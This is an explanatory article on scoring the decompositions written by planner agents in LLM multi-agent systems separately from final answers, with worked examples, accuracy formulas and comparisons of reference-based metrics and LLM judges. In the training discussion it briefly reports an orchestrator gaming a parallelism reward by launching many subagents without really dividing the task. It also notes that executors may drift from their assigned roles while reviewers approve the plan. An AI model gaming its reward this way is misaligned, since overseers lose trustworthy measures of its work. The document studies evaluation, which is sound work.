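# Scoring Task Decomposition Separately from Final Answers in Multi-Agent Systems

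## What does it mean to score a decomposition rather than an answer?

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller questions, answering them, and combining the answers. Many systems built on large language models (LLMs) now work this way, often with several models sharing the work. In one common arrangement, which *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls hierarchical, a leader plans and followers carry out its instructions. Such systems can be large. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company Moonshot reports up to 100 subordinate agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, and up to 300 agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6.

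The planner is the model, agent or person that writes the decomposition, which is the set of subquestions or subtasks and the dependencies between them. A planner that also delegates and schedules the parts is an orchestrator. An executor answers one subquestion or carries out one subtask, and the aggregator combines the sub-answers into a final answer. One model can fill several of these roles. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a language model breaks a hard problem into a list of easier ones and then solves them in order, building on the earlier answers.

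A final-answer score measures whether the whole system's output is right, however the system reached it, while a decomposition score rates the subquestions without considering whether the final answer is correct. Evaluations of multi-agent systems have mostly relied on final answers, as Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) complain in *SwarmBench*, their test of language models as orchestrators.

### One question, from planner to aggregator

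Suppose the question is "Which of two film directors lived longer?", and that Director A lived from 1900 to 1980 and Director B from 1910 to 1970. A competent planner splits this into four lookups, one for each director's birth year and one for each director's death year. Executors can run the lookups in any order because none needs the result of another. The aggregator subtracts, gets 80 years for A and 60 for B, and names A.

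Real test sets contain many questions like this. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 192,606 questions generated from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Some are about the directors of two named films. Naming the films instead of the directors adds a dependency, because an executor must find out who directed each film before anyone can look up a date.

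*How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* (Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) breaks each lifespan question into four subquestions about dates, two about age at death, and one that compares the ages. Here the subtraction and the comparison are subquestions, whereas in the directors example the aggregator does both. Either layout works, but the choice determines whether an arithmetic error counts against an executor or the aggregator.

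If the planner asks only for the two death years, the executors return 1980 and 1970, the aggregator picks the later death, and the system correctly names A. If Director B's dates were 1920–1990 instead, A would still have lived longer, by 80 years to 70, but B would have died later, so the same subquestions would lead the system to name B, which is wrong.

A little algebra shows when the shortcut works. Write *b* for a birth year and *d* for a death year. Director A lived longer exactly when

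*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub> > *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>.

Asking only for death years replaces the difference in birth years, on the right-hand side, with zero. If B lived from 1910 to 1970, the true comparison is 10 > −10 and the shortcut's is 10 > 0, and both hold. If B lived from 1920 to 1990, the true comparison is −10 > −20, which holds, but the shortcut's is −10 > 0, which does not. Leaving ties aside, the shortcut fails whenever the director who died later was born later by more than the gap between the deaths. Its final-answer score therefore depends on which pairs of people are in the test set. Random guessing would get half of these two-way questions right on average.

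In one example from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, a flawed decomposition can reach the right answer. The question asks whether Theodor Haecker (4 June 1879 to 9 April 1945) or Harry Vaughan Watkins (10 September 1875 to 16 May 1945) lived longer. Comparing only their death years gives a tie. Comparing their full death dates gives the correct answer, Watkins, but he died only five weeks after Haecker and lived nearly four years longer mostly because he was born earlier.

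Here, a split is sound if true answers to all its subquestions are enough to settle the original question, whatever the facts turn out to be. The death-year split fails this test, and a better aggregator could not fix it, because the same two death years are consistent with either director having lived longer. If A died in 1980 and B in 1990, then A lived longer with birth years of 1900 for A and 1920 for B, but B lived longer if both were born in 1900. Soundness also depends on the question, since the two death years are enough to answer "Which director died later?"

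This is a minimum standard. A "split" with a single subquestion that repeats the original question would pass it without helping. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case. They gave a Claude model arithmetic problems of the form (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where each ∘ is an operation, and compared solving in one step with planning first. They scored each decomposition against a three-step reference, the gold decomposition. Both approaches reached the right answers, but their decomposition scores differed. On arithmetic this easy, though, a low score indicates a missing plan, which is less serious than a misleading one.

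### Four combinations of split and answer

A sound decomposition can also lead to a wrong answer. With the original dates, 1900–1980 for A and 1910–1970 for B, the planner might correctly request all four years, but one executor might misreport A's birth year as 1930. The aggregator would then compute 50 years for A and 60 for B, and the system would wrongly name B.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
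|---|---|---|
| **Sound split:** birth and death years | A 1900–1980, B 1910–1970, all four years reported correctly. System names A. | Same lives, but an executor gives A's birth year as 1930. System names B. *Wrongly blamed decomposition* |
| **Faulty split:** death years only | A 1900–1980, B 1910–1970. System names A. *Hidden bad decomposition* | A 1900–1980, B 1920–1990. System names B. |

A hidden bad decomposition is a faulty split that goes unnoticed because the final answer was correct. A wrongly blamed decomposition is a sound split that an evaluator marks down because an executor or the aggregator failed. In the other two cells, the final-answer score happens to match the quality of the planner's split.

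The table assumes that the executors make no errors except in one cell. If the executor in that cell had given A's birth year as 1905 instead of 1930, A's lifespan would have come out at 75 years and the system would still have named the right director. Errors can also cancel out. With B's dates at 1920–1990 and only death years requested, an executor that misreports B's death year as 1970 leads the system to the correct answer, so a bad plan and a bad lookup together get full marks.

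Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa measured a gap of this kind between answers and steps. They trained a reading-comprehension model, NumNet+, on their date questions and tested it separately on the main questions and the subquestions. Its F1 score, a 0–100 measure of overlap with the expected answer, was 81.6 on main questions that require ages but 36.0 on computing the ages themselves. The model is old and wrote no decomposition of its own, so the result isn't evidence about planners, but it does show that a system can name the right person far more often than it can calculate the ages that the answer supposedly depends on.

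### What the distinction changes in practice

An engineer who sees only a wrong answer does not know what to repair. Finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run is called failure attribution. In the directors example, the right repair depends on which agent failed. If the planner asked only for death years, a more accurate lookup model would not help, because both years were already correct. If an executor misreported a birth year, rewriting the planner's instructions would not fix the error and might spoil a good plan.

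Rerunning the system does not replace finding the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps. The model recovered fully from a failed tool by doing the calculation itself. When the fault was an ambiguous instruction, it reached the right final result about 30 per cent of the time. The other three faults, including corrupted context and premature action, led to failure every time, and retrying only delayed detection. The planted fault stayed in place during the retry, so the experiment's design almost guaranteed this outcome. But a planner's mistake also stays in place during a retry, so a plan that mistakenly asks for two death years will get the same two years again.

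*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) recommends checking the success of each step after it runs and of the whole plan at the end. These checks would handle most of the cases in the table. A check on each lookup could catch the misreported birth year. If the lookups were correct but the answer was wrong, the split or the aggregator would be suspect. The hidden bad decomposition passes both checks because every lookup succeeded and the answer was right. To catch it, someone has to read the subquestions and notice that the birth years are missing.

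The opposite mistake, rejecting a good decomposition, is easy to make when only one model is used to execute it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports scores on a task that requires tracing investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts designed one decomposition, with separate agents to extract and calculate for each investor, and ordinary code to run them in order. It raised the score from 57.0 to 96.5 with GPT-5, from 26.1 to 36.1 with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 22.1 to 22.6 with GPT-4o. A team that had tried only GPT-4o would reasonably have rejected the design. This comparison is a swap experiment, which replaces the planner or the executor while holding the other fixed. Because the model changed in all the agents at once, the comparison does not show which of them limited the score with GPT-4o.

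The aggregator may also be the source of a failure. Gao and colleagues used an LLM judge to score ten orchestrator models separately on decomposition, delegation and aggregation, and aggregation consistently scored lowest. If that judge is reliable, a good deal of the effort that goes into improving plans would be better spent on improving the step that combines the results.

This difficulty is worse in training, because the score changes the system. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for a shared result among the decisions or agents that produced it, usually to train them. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, that a reward based only on the outcome can penalise one wrong tool call early in a run and dozens of correct later actions equally. In the directors example, such a reward would strengthen the habit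 of asking only for death years each time that happened to produce the right answer, and would weaken the habit of asking for all four years each time a failed lookup led to a wrong one. Some of this noise averages out over many examples, but the lucky successes do not if the training questions favour the shortcut.

Moonshot's Kimi Team cite this ambiguity in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) as a reason for training only the orchestrator and keeping its subagents fixed. They also describe how an orchestrator rewarded for working in parallel can exploit the reward by launching many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task.

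The last reason to score decompositions is that people sometimes have to judge work whose result they cannot check. Factored cognition means solving a large problem through many small tasks, where each contributor sees little of the rest. The research group Ought presents the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who may delegate further. The person at the top never sees most of the work, so they depend on the questions being the right ones.

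In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process, which means judging whether each piece of work is the right thing to do. For policy questions and forecasts over decades, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get, which leaves process to supervise. Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the modules, without having watched earlier copies succeed. Similarly, in the directors example, a reader who knows neither director can see that death years do not settle who lived longer, and so can check the plan without knowing the answer.

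It is unclear how far this carries over to systems with hundreds of agents. A person can read a list of subquestions but can hardly read 4,000 steps of execution, so errors in execution can go unnoticed even when the plan is sound. Ought itself also warns that developers can almost always raise a chosen metric by training all the components together on the final result, and that the components then drift away from the roles the decomposition gave them. A reviewer could therefore approve a sensible list of subquestions while the executors were doing something else.

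## How much can a final-answer score reveal about the decomposition?

One right or wrong final answer is weak evidence about the subquestions behind it. An average over many questions could be better evidence, but only with a rule that relates the reliability of each stage to overall reliability. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest such rule.

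In the RDD method, one language model acts as planner, executor and aggregator in turn. It either splits a problem into subproblems or declares it a "unit problem" and solves it directly. It treats each subproblem the same way, so a large problem becomes a tree with unit problems at the bottom. The model then merges their answers level by level until it has answered the original question.

### The product formula

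Suppose the planner splits a problem into *w* parts. Let *s* be the chance that the split is correct, *m* the chance that the merge is correct, and *p*<sub>i</sub> the chance that the model solves part *i*. If the final answer is right only when all of these steps succeed, its accuracy *A* is

*A* = *s* × *m* × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>w</sub>.

If the model splits part *i* again, *p*<sub>i</sub> is itself a product of the same form.

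The formula follows from the chain rule of probability. The chance that everything succeeds is the chance that the split is correct, times the chance that the parts are correct given a correct split, times the chance that the merge is correct given a correct split and correct parts. The steps need not be independent, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes for a similar chain. But each factor must be the success rate when the earlier steps have gone right, which may differ from the rate when a part is tested on its own.

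An executor's success rate on a given subquestion can change a lot with the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Across four DeepSeek models, average success on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, which the second did not need. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the extra answer may not have caused the increase.

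### Two conditions for splitting to pay

Splitting improves accuracy only if *A* is greater than *u*, the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two necessary conditions.

First, splitting and merging must together be more reliable than a direct attempt (*s* × *m* > *u*). No *p*<sub>i</sub> can exceed 1, so *A* is at most *s* × *m* and can exceed *u* only if *s* × *m* does.

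Second, each part must be easier than the whole (*p*<sub>i</sub> > *u*). The other factors are at most 1, so *A* is at most *p*<sub>i</sub>, and a single part that is no easier than the whole rules out any gain.

The paper states the second condition more strongly than its proof supports. The condition requires the model to be better at solving every part *directly* than at solving the whole directly, even when the model will split that part again. But a system can succeed without meeting this requirement. Guessing answers "Which of two directors lived longer?" correctly half the time, while a model might answer "How many days did Director A live?" correctly only 40% of the time in one step. If splitting that part into date lookups and a subtraction raises its success rate to 98%, and the same is true for Director B, the whole system can reach 96%. The condition does hold for the parts at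 the bottom of the tree, which the model solves without further splitting.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a gain. With *u* = 0.80, *s* × *m* = 0.95 and four parts at 0.90 each, both conditions hold, but *A* is only 0.62.

The final-answer score puts a lower bound on how often the system splits tasks correctly, because no factor in the formula can be smaller than the product. A system that answers correctly 95% of the time must split correctly at least 95% of the time. If it answers correctly only 50% of the time, it could be splitting correctly anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time.

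### One score, different systems

The table applies the formula to two invented systems, each with three parts. The last two rows show the total if one component became perfect and the others stayed the same.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct splits | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Correct merges | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success on each part | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| **Final answers right** | **62.3%** | **62.4%** |
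| With a perfect planner | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| With perfect executors | 85.5% | 63.7% |

The first system needs better executors and the second needs a better planner, but their scores are nearly the same. A larger test set would measure the 62% more precisely but would not show which system has which problem. Showing that requires grading the decompositions or running a swap experiment.

A correct split can go with almost any final score if the task is long enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They fixed the split in advance, at one move per model call. If each call is right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run is effectively zero. Their remedy is to sample each move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. When a correct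 answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*<sup>k</sup> / (*p*<sup>k</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>).

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing without an error and a lead of four gives 99%, even though the decomposition is the same. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without a mistake.

In practice, too, systems with identical scores can have different faults. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept five tax subtasks fixed and varied how many language-model workers shared them. Two workers and three workers each got 83% of 200 runs right, with 34 failures. A rule engine supplied the correct result for every subtask, so Santos could find the earliest mistake in each failed run. With two workers, none of these mistakes concerned which country's tax applied,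 15 concerned the tax rate, and 19 came in the last step, which decides whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. With three workers, the counts were 7, 10 and 17. These are small numbers from 40 synthetic cases, but the final scores do not show the difference.

### What RDD's stages scored

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the stages of RDD separately on letter concatenation, where the model takes the letter at a given position from each word in a list and joins the letters. They ran Llama 3 70B on 100 lists of each length. The prompts contained worked examples of letter concatenation in the task-specific setting and of other kinds of task in the generic setting.

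| Words in list | Setting | Splitting | Merging | Solving unit problems | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Task-specific | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | Task-specific | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 20 | Task-specific | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 50 | Task-specific | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 70 | Task-specific | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 90 | Task-specific | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
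| 5 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 10 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 20 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 50 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 70 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 90 | Generic | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

In the generic setting, final accuracy falls from 93% to 11% while splitting accuracy stays at 1.00. Judging the planner by final answers would suggest that it fails on about nine in ten long lists, even though almost all its splits were correct. Dividing a list of words is easy for a planner, though, so these scores don't show how well it would split harder tasks.

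Multiplying the stage rates in the last row gives 0.73, far above the measured 0.11. Those rates are averages over every level of the tree, and a long list needs many merges and many direct solutions. The model made 2,562 calls for the 100 longest lists, or about 26 per list. If every split makes two parts, that is roughly eight splits, eight merges and nine direct solutions, and 0.81<sup>8</sup> × 0.90<sup>9</sup> is about 0.07. The same calculation gives 0.86 for 10 words, where the measured figure is 0.85, and 0.63 for 20 words, where it is 0.71. Repeated multiplication therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, but its estimates are too low for 20 words and for the longest lists. Averaging across levels or merges that repaired mistakes could explain the gap.

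A low final score also does not mean splitting was a bad idea. The researchers compared RDD with methods that reason through the whole problem in one chain, and let those methods sample many answers so that they used similar amounts of computation. With task-specific examples, RDD overtook least-to-most prompting on lists of between 20 and 50 words. With generic examples, it overtook chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step, between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, which replaces each word with its length and then reverses the list, the crossover came between 5 and 7 words. At 50 words in the generic setting, RDD got only 42% of lists right but still did better than chain-of-thought prompting.

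### When the merging step repairs errors

The product formula treats any early mistake as fatal, but RDD's merging prompt invites the model to fix mistakes in the sub-answers. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues saw the model do this after faulty splits. Sometimes the planner wrote a dependency in the wrong format, so a subproblem was missing its data, such as an instruction to reverse a list with no list attached. Because the merging prompt also includes the parent problem, the model was able to ignore the broken subproblem and solve the parent directly. When that worked, the final answer was correct even though the decomposition was bad, so the final-answer score hid the fault.

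A formula that allows for repair needs two success rates for the merging step. Let *g* be the chance that the split and all the sub-answers are correct. Let *k* be the chance that the merge then produces the right answer, and *r* the chance that it produces the right answer when something earlier was wrong. Then

*A* = *g* × *k* + (1 − *g*) × *r*.

The product formula is the special case *r* = 0. With *g* = 0.50, *k* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.60, the total is 0.775, even though half of all runs reached the merging step with an error. The total is therefore no longer a lower bound on the quality of the splits. The proof of the first condition for splitting to be worthwhile also no longer holds, because it relied on *A* being at most *s* × *m*. In the extreme case, the merging step ignores the sub-answers and solves the task from scratch. Then *k* and *r* both equal *u*, and the total equals *u* whatever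 the planner wrote, so the final-answer score contains no information about the decomposition.

Repair rates vary widely. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any model call that revises an earlier answer. Mistral answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then answered them again after being shown a worked solution from Llama 3.2. The second attempt corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, raising accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. With the roles reversed, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

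The scores before and after a step are not enough to recover these rates. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, corrected all nine and spoiled 17, or done anything in between that gives the same totals.

Later steps can repair more when they have the original question. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a four-stage pipeline on competition mathematics problems with gemma-3-12B. With the same stages and instructions, 15.0% of final answers were right when each stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% were right when every stage also received the original problem. A single call to the model scored 79.5%. A grader who read only the list of stages would give both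 versions of the pipeline the same mark, though one could count the missing information as a fault in the decomposition's dependencies.

It is possible to keep an exact product by defining its factors differently. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, study systems that cut a long text into chunks, and they multiply three ratios:

- the score with perfect sub-answers and an ideal aggregator, divided by a perfect score
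- the score with perfect sub-answers and the real aggregator, divided by the score with the ideal one
- the score of the real system, divided by the score with perfect sub-answers and the real aggregator.

The intermediate scores cancel, so the product of the ratios always equals the real system's score divided by a perfect score, whether or not the aggregator repairs errors. The first ratio isolates the decomposition because it measures how much of the task the best possible executors and aggregator could still complete. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these ratios can't be calculated from ordinary test scores, so they use indirect signs, such as how results change with chunk size.

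### When faulty splits succeed

A faulty split can also lead to a right answer without any repair, as the death-year shortcut sometimes does. How often this happens depends on the test. One task in Xu and colleagues' paper is to find the second smallest number in a long list. A sound plan is to get the *two* smallest numbers from each chunk. Suppose a planner asks only for the second smallest in each chunk, and the aggregator picks the lowest number it receives. The answer is then right exactly when the two smallest numbers in the whole list fall in the same chunk. For 100 different numbers in random order, the chance of this is 49 in 99 with two equal chunks and 9 in 99 with ten.

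The next calculation uses invented figures and allows for such successes. Suppose 70% of a planner's splits are sound, and the system answers correctly 80% of the time after a sound split and 40% after a faulty one. A stronger executor then raises those two accuracy rates to 95% and 80%, while the planner stays the same.

| Per 1,000 questions (invented figures) | Weaker executor | Stronger executor |
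|---|---|---|
| Sound split, right answer | 560 | 665 |
| Faulty split, right answer | 120 | 240 |
| Sound split, wrong answer | 140 | 35 |
| Faulty split, wrong answer | 180 | 60 |
| **Final-answer score** | **68%** | **90.5%** |
| **Right answers that hide a faulty split** | **18%** | **27%** |
| **Wrong answers that follow a sound split** | **44%** | **37%** |

With the weaker executor, 120 of the 680 right answers (about 18%) follow a faulty split. Of the 320 wrong answers, 140 (44%) follow a sound split, so an evaluator who blamed the planner for every wrong answer would be mistaken in those cases. With the stronger executor and the same planner, the final-answer score rises by more than 22 points, and the share of right answers that follow a faulty split rises to about 27%.

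The hidden share does not have to rise when executors improve. Write *q* for the share of sound splits, *a* for accuracy after a sound split and *b* for accuracy after a faulty one. The share of right answers that hide a faulty split is

(1 − *q*) × *b* / (*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*).

For a given *q*, the hidden share depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, which rises from 0.50 to 0.84 in the example. Such a rise would be realistic if the stronger model could work around a bad plan, for instance by recalling birth years that nobody asked it to look up. If it only made fewer mistakes on sound plans, with *a* rising to 95% and *b* staying at 40%, the hidden share would fall to 15%.

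The calculation assumes that every split is either sound or faulty, that someone has classified each one correctly, and that changing the executor does not change what the planner writes. It does not assume that errors are independent, because *a* and *b* are averages over whatever questions fall into each group. An engineer therefore cannot assume that repairing the splits would close the gap between *a* and *b*. Hard questions may cause both faulty splits and failed lookups, in which case repairing the splits would not raise accuracy on those questions from 40% to 80%.

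Very different planners could produce the score of 68%. With *a* at 80%, the score is 68% if 85% of splits are sound and faulty ones never succeed, and every right answer then comes from a sound split. The score is also 68% if only 40% of splits are sound and faulty ones succeed 60% of the time, but then more than half of the right answers come from faulty splits.

Someone who knew *a* and *b* could work backwards from the final-answer score *A* to the share of sound splits:

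*q* = (*A* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With the weaker executor, this gives (0.68 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.70, the correct value. The estimate becomes less reliable as executors get better at recovering from bad plans, because the gap between *a* and *b* narrows. An error of one percentage point in the measured score shifts the estimate of *q* by 2.5 points with the weaker executor and by almost 7 with the stronger one. Measuring *a* and *b* also requires someone to sort a sample of runs by whether the split was sound, which means grading the subquestions.

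## How can subquestions be graded without looking at the final answer?

Researchers mainly grade subquestions by comparing them with a gold decomposition, asking a judge to score them against a rubric, or predicting whether an available executor could answer each one. These methods can disagree sharply about the same decomposition.

### Comparing a split with a gold decomposition

This method needs a reference split for every test question. *Break It Down* (2020) presents BREAK, a set of 83,978 decompositions that 64 crowd workers wrote for questions from ten existing datasets. Experts reviewed 500 of them and judged 97.4% correct. For a question about which of two films came out first, *Charley and the Angel* or *The Boatniks*, the gold decomposition is to look up both release dates and pick the earlier one. Applying the same pattern to the two directors would give the faulty death-year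 split, so each reference has to fit its own question, even when another question looks similar.

In OrchestraBench, Chen and colleagues name three measures for comparing a system's decomposition with a reference decomposition. Delegation fidelity is the share of the reference's intermediate results that the system recovers. Granularity error appears to be the difference between the two in number of steps, since a one-step answer scored 2 against a three-step reference. Wasted subtasks are presumably those that match nothing in the reference, but the results include no figures for them.

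Suppose the gold decomposition for the directors consists of the four lookups. A planner that asks only for death years recovers two of the four reference results, 1980 and 1970. Its fidelity is 0.50, its granularity error is 2, and none of its lookups are wasted.

Chen and colleagues compared planning first with solving in one step on 20 arithmetic problems, and all 40 answers were right. Planning first scored 1.00 on fidelity with no granularity error, while the single-step runs scored 0.37 with a granularity error of 2. But the single-step runs were never asked to split the task, and their fidelity score was almost automatic because the last of the three reference results is the final answer. A correct one-step answer should therefore recover one result in three, or 0.33. The test also did not compare a good plan with a bad one, and one Claude model simulated the whole pipeline.

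Because fidelity counts results, an executor's mistake can lower it. If the planner requests all four years and an executor wrongly reports A's birth year as 1930, fidelity drops to 0.75 even though the decomposition is sound. Comparing the subquestions themselves avoids this problem.

The strictest such comparison is exact match, which gives 1 for a split identical to the reference and 0 for anything else. Graph edit distance allows partial credit. It treats the split as a graph of subquestions and dependencies, and totals the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn it into the reference. BREAK's version divides this total by the size of the larger graph. The death-year split lacks two of four subquestions, so its distance is 2/4, or 0.50. *Question Decomposition Tree for Answering Complex Questions over Knowledge Bases* (2023) uses both measures, along with BLEU and ROUGE,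 which count overlapping words and phrases. It also reports how often a split has the same depth as its reference. The death-year split would get full marks on depth alone, because both it and the four lookups have a single level.

Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, match subtasks by meaning before they compare structure:

1. A language model converts each subtask into a vector. Two subtasks can match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.6.
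2. An algorithm pairs each predicted subtask with at most one reference subtask, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.
3. To score order, the program finds the longest sequence of matched subtasks that follows an order the reference allows. To score dependencies, it finds the largest set of matched subtasks that have the same links in both graphs.
4. Dividing the size of that sequence or set by the number of predicted subtasks gives the precision *p*, and dividing it by the number of reference subtasks gives the recall *r*. The score is F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

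For the death-year split, *p* is 2/2 and *r* is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67. The next table shows the measures for four ways of splitting the directors question. Two subquestions count as a match only if they ask for the same fact.

| Split | Sound? | Delegation fidelity | Granularity error | Wasted subtasks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years (the reference) | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four years, two ages and a comparison | Yes | 1.00 | 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
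| Each director's age at death | Yes | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Death years only | No | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Asking for each director's age at death is a good plan if an executor can find the ages, but it has the worst scores in the table. The faulty split scores better on fidelity, waste and F1.

Valid alternatives of this kind are common. BREAK examined 100 splits from its best model, 50 standard and 50 coarser. Of the standard splits, 24% matched the reference exactly and another 30% differed from it but were equivalent. For the coarser splits, the figures were 8% and 46%. Exact match would therefore have rejected about 56% of the acceptable standard splits and 85% of the acceptable coarser ones. One question was how many objects in a picture were not cylinders. The reference removes the cylinders and counts what is left, whereas the model counted all the objects and subtracted the number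 of cylinders. BREAK also has a variant of graph edit distance that allows merging and splitting steps, but it takes so long to compute that BREAK used it only on graphs of up to five steps.

The same problem makes low scores hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote many of the reference workflows that Qiao and colleagues use, after seeing a correct sequence of actions. Without that sequence, it scored 67.3 out of 100 for order and 52.5 for dependencies. Qiao and colleagues attribute these scores to weak planning, and when they checked its low-scoring workflows by hand, they found subtasks that were too large or too vague. Some of the shortfall could still come from workable plans that differ from the references. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's references scored 70.4 for dependencies, far above GPT-4, but on a database task outside its training it scored 48.7 to GPT-4's 54.4.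 Both results would be expected if the model had partly learned the style of the references.

It often helps to know where a split differs from the reference as well as by how much. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses two decision trees for this. The first checks whether the generated plan captures each human-written step and labels absent ones "missing". The second checks whether each generated step is relevant to the human plan. For the death-year split, they would show two missing steps and no irrelevant ones, so an engineer would know which steps to add.

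A split can also match the reference in structure but contain a badly worded instruction. When Chen and colleagues made one instruction ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right result in about 30% of runs, Haiku 4.5 in 20% and Opus 4.8 in 10%. Sonnet's rate rose to 40% when the researchers presented the arithmetic as a loan approval, perhaps because the business roles hinted at the intended operation. However, its recovery from a failed tool fell from 100% to 70%. An ambiguous instruction near the start spoiled an average of 0.7 later stages in a three-stage pipeline and 3.7 in a seven-stage one.

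Knowing the correct intermediate values makes such faults much easier to repair. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the model the true value from the previous stage and let it correct anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of faults other than tool failures, compared with 8% without the true value, which was the same rate as with no special help. People who run multi-agent systems on new tasks rarely have true intermediate values or a reference split, so they need a way to grade plans without either.

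### Asking a judge to apply a rubric

A judge, usually a language model, reads the planner's work and scores it against written criteria. The judge needs no reference split, so it can give full marks to a plan nobody anticipated, such as one with a subquestion about each director's age at death.

Gao and colleagues built SwarmBench's judge to read the record of a whole run and give the orchestrator three separate scores from 0 to 100:

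- **Decomposition:** whether the subproblems are few, meaningful and distinct, and fit the structure and dependencies of the task.
- **Delegation:** whether each subagent has a specific role, a suitable underlying model and a bounded task.
- **Aggregation:** whether the orchestrator waits for the relevant results, compares them and resolves disagreements.

The prompt tells the judge to score the orchestrator's actions, not the correctness of the final answer. It also defines each score range. For example, 90–100 means excellent, well-structured work, and 10–39 means weak or heavily incomplete work.

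On this scale, the four lookups for the directors might get 95. A judge that noticed the missing birth years might give the death-year split 30. A less careful judge could give it 90 because the two lookups are concrete, do not overlap and can run in parallel, which the rubric rewards. The rubric does not directly test whether true answers to the subquestions would settle the original question.

SwarmBench contains 400 examples across eight tasks. Its orchestrators may not use tools or answer the tasks themselves, and they all choose subagents from the same six models, so differences in their scores are less likely to come from access to better subagents. GPT-5.4 received the highest and most consistent scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397b formed a second group, in which Claude was more even across the three dimensions and Qwen was stronger on decomposition and delegation. Weaker models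 fell furthest behind on aggregation. Decomposition scores were lowest for competition mathematics, which requires breaking a hard problem into manageable intermediate steps.

GPT-5.4 also had the best final results on most tasks. Good orchestration could explain both, but a judge that reads the whole run can see how it turned out, and the outcome may influence the score even if the judge is told to ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) avoids this by showing its judge only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan. In the directors example, such a judge would see the same two subquestions whether Director B lived from 1910 to 1970 or from 1920 to 1990, so a lucky choice of people could not raise the score. But this judge cannot assess how an orchestrator revises its plan as results arrive, which is much of what SwarmBench tests.

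To check their judge, Gao and colleagues had a human annotator score 50 runs from each task on the same three dimensions. The correlation between the human's and the judge's scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, was 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for aggregation. The rank correlations were 0.70, 0.68 and 0.74. These correlations are high enough to compare groups of runs, but a correlation of 0.79 still leaves more than a third of the variation in decomposition scores unexplained. Because only one person scored the runs, we also can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

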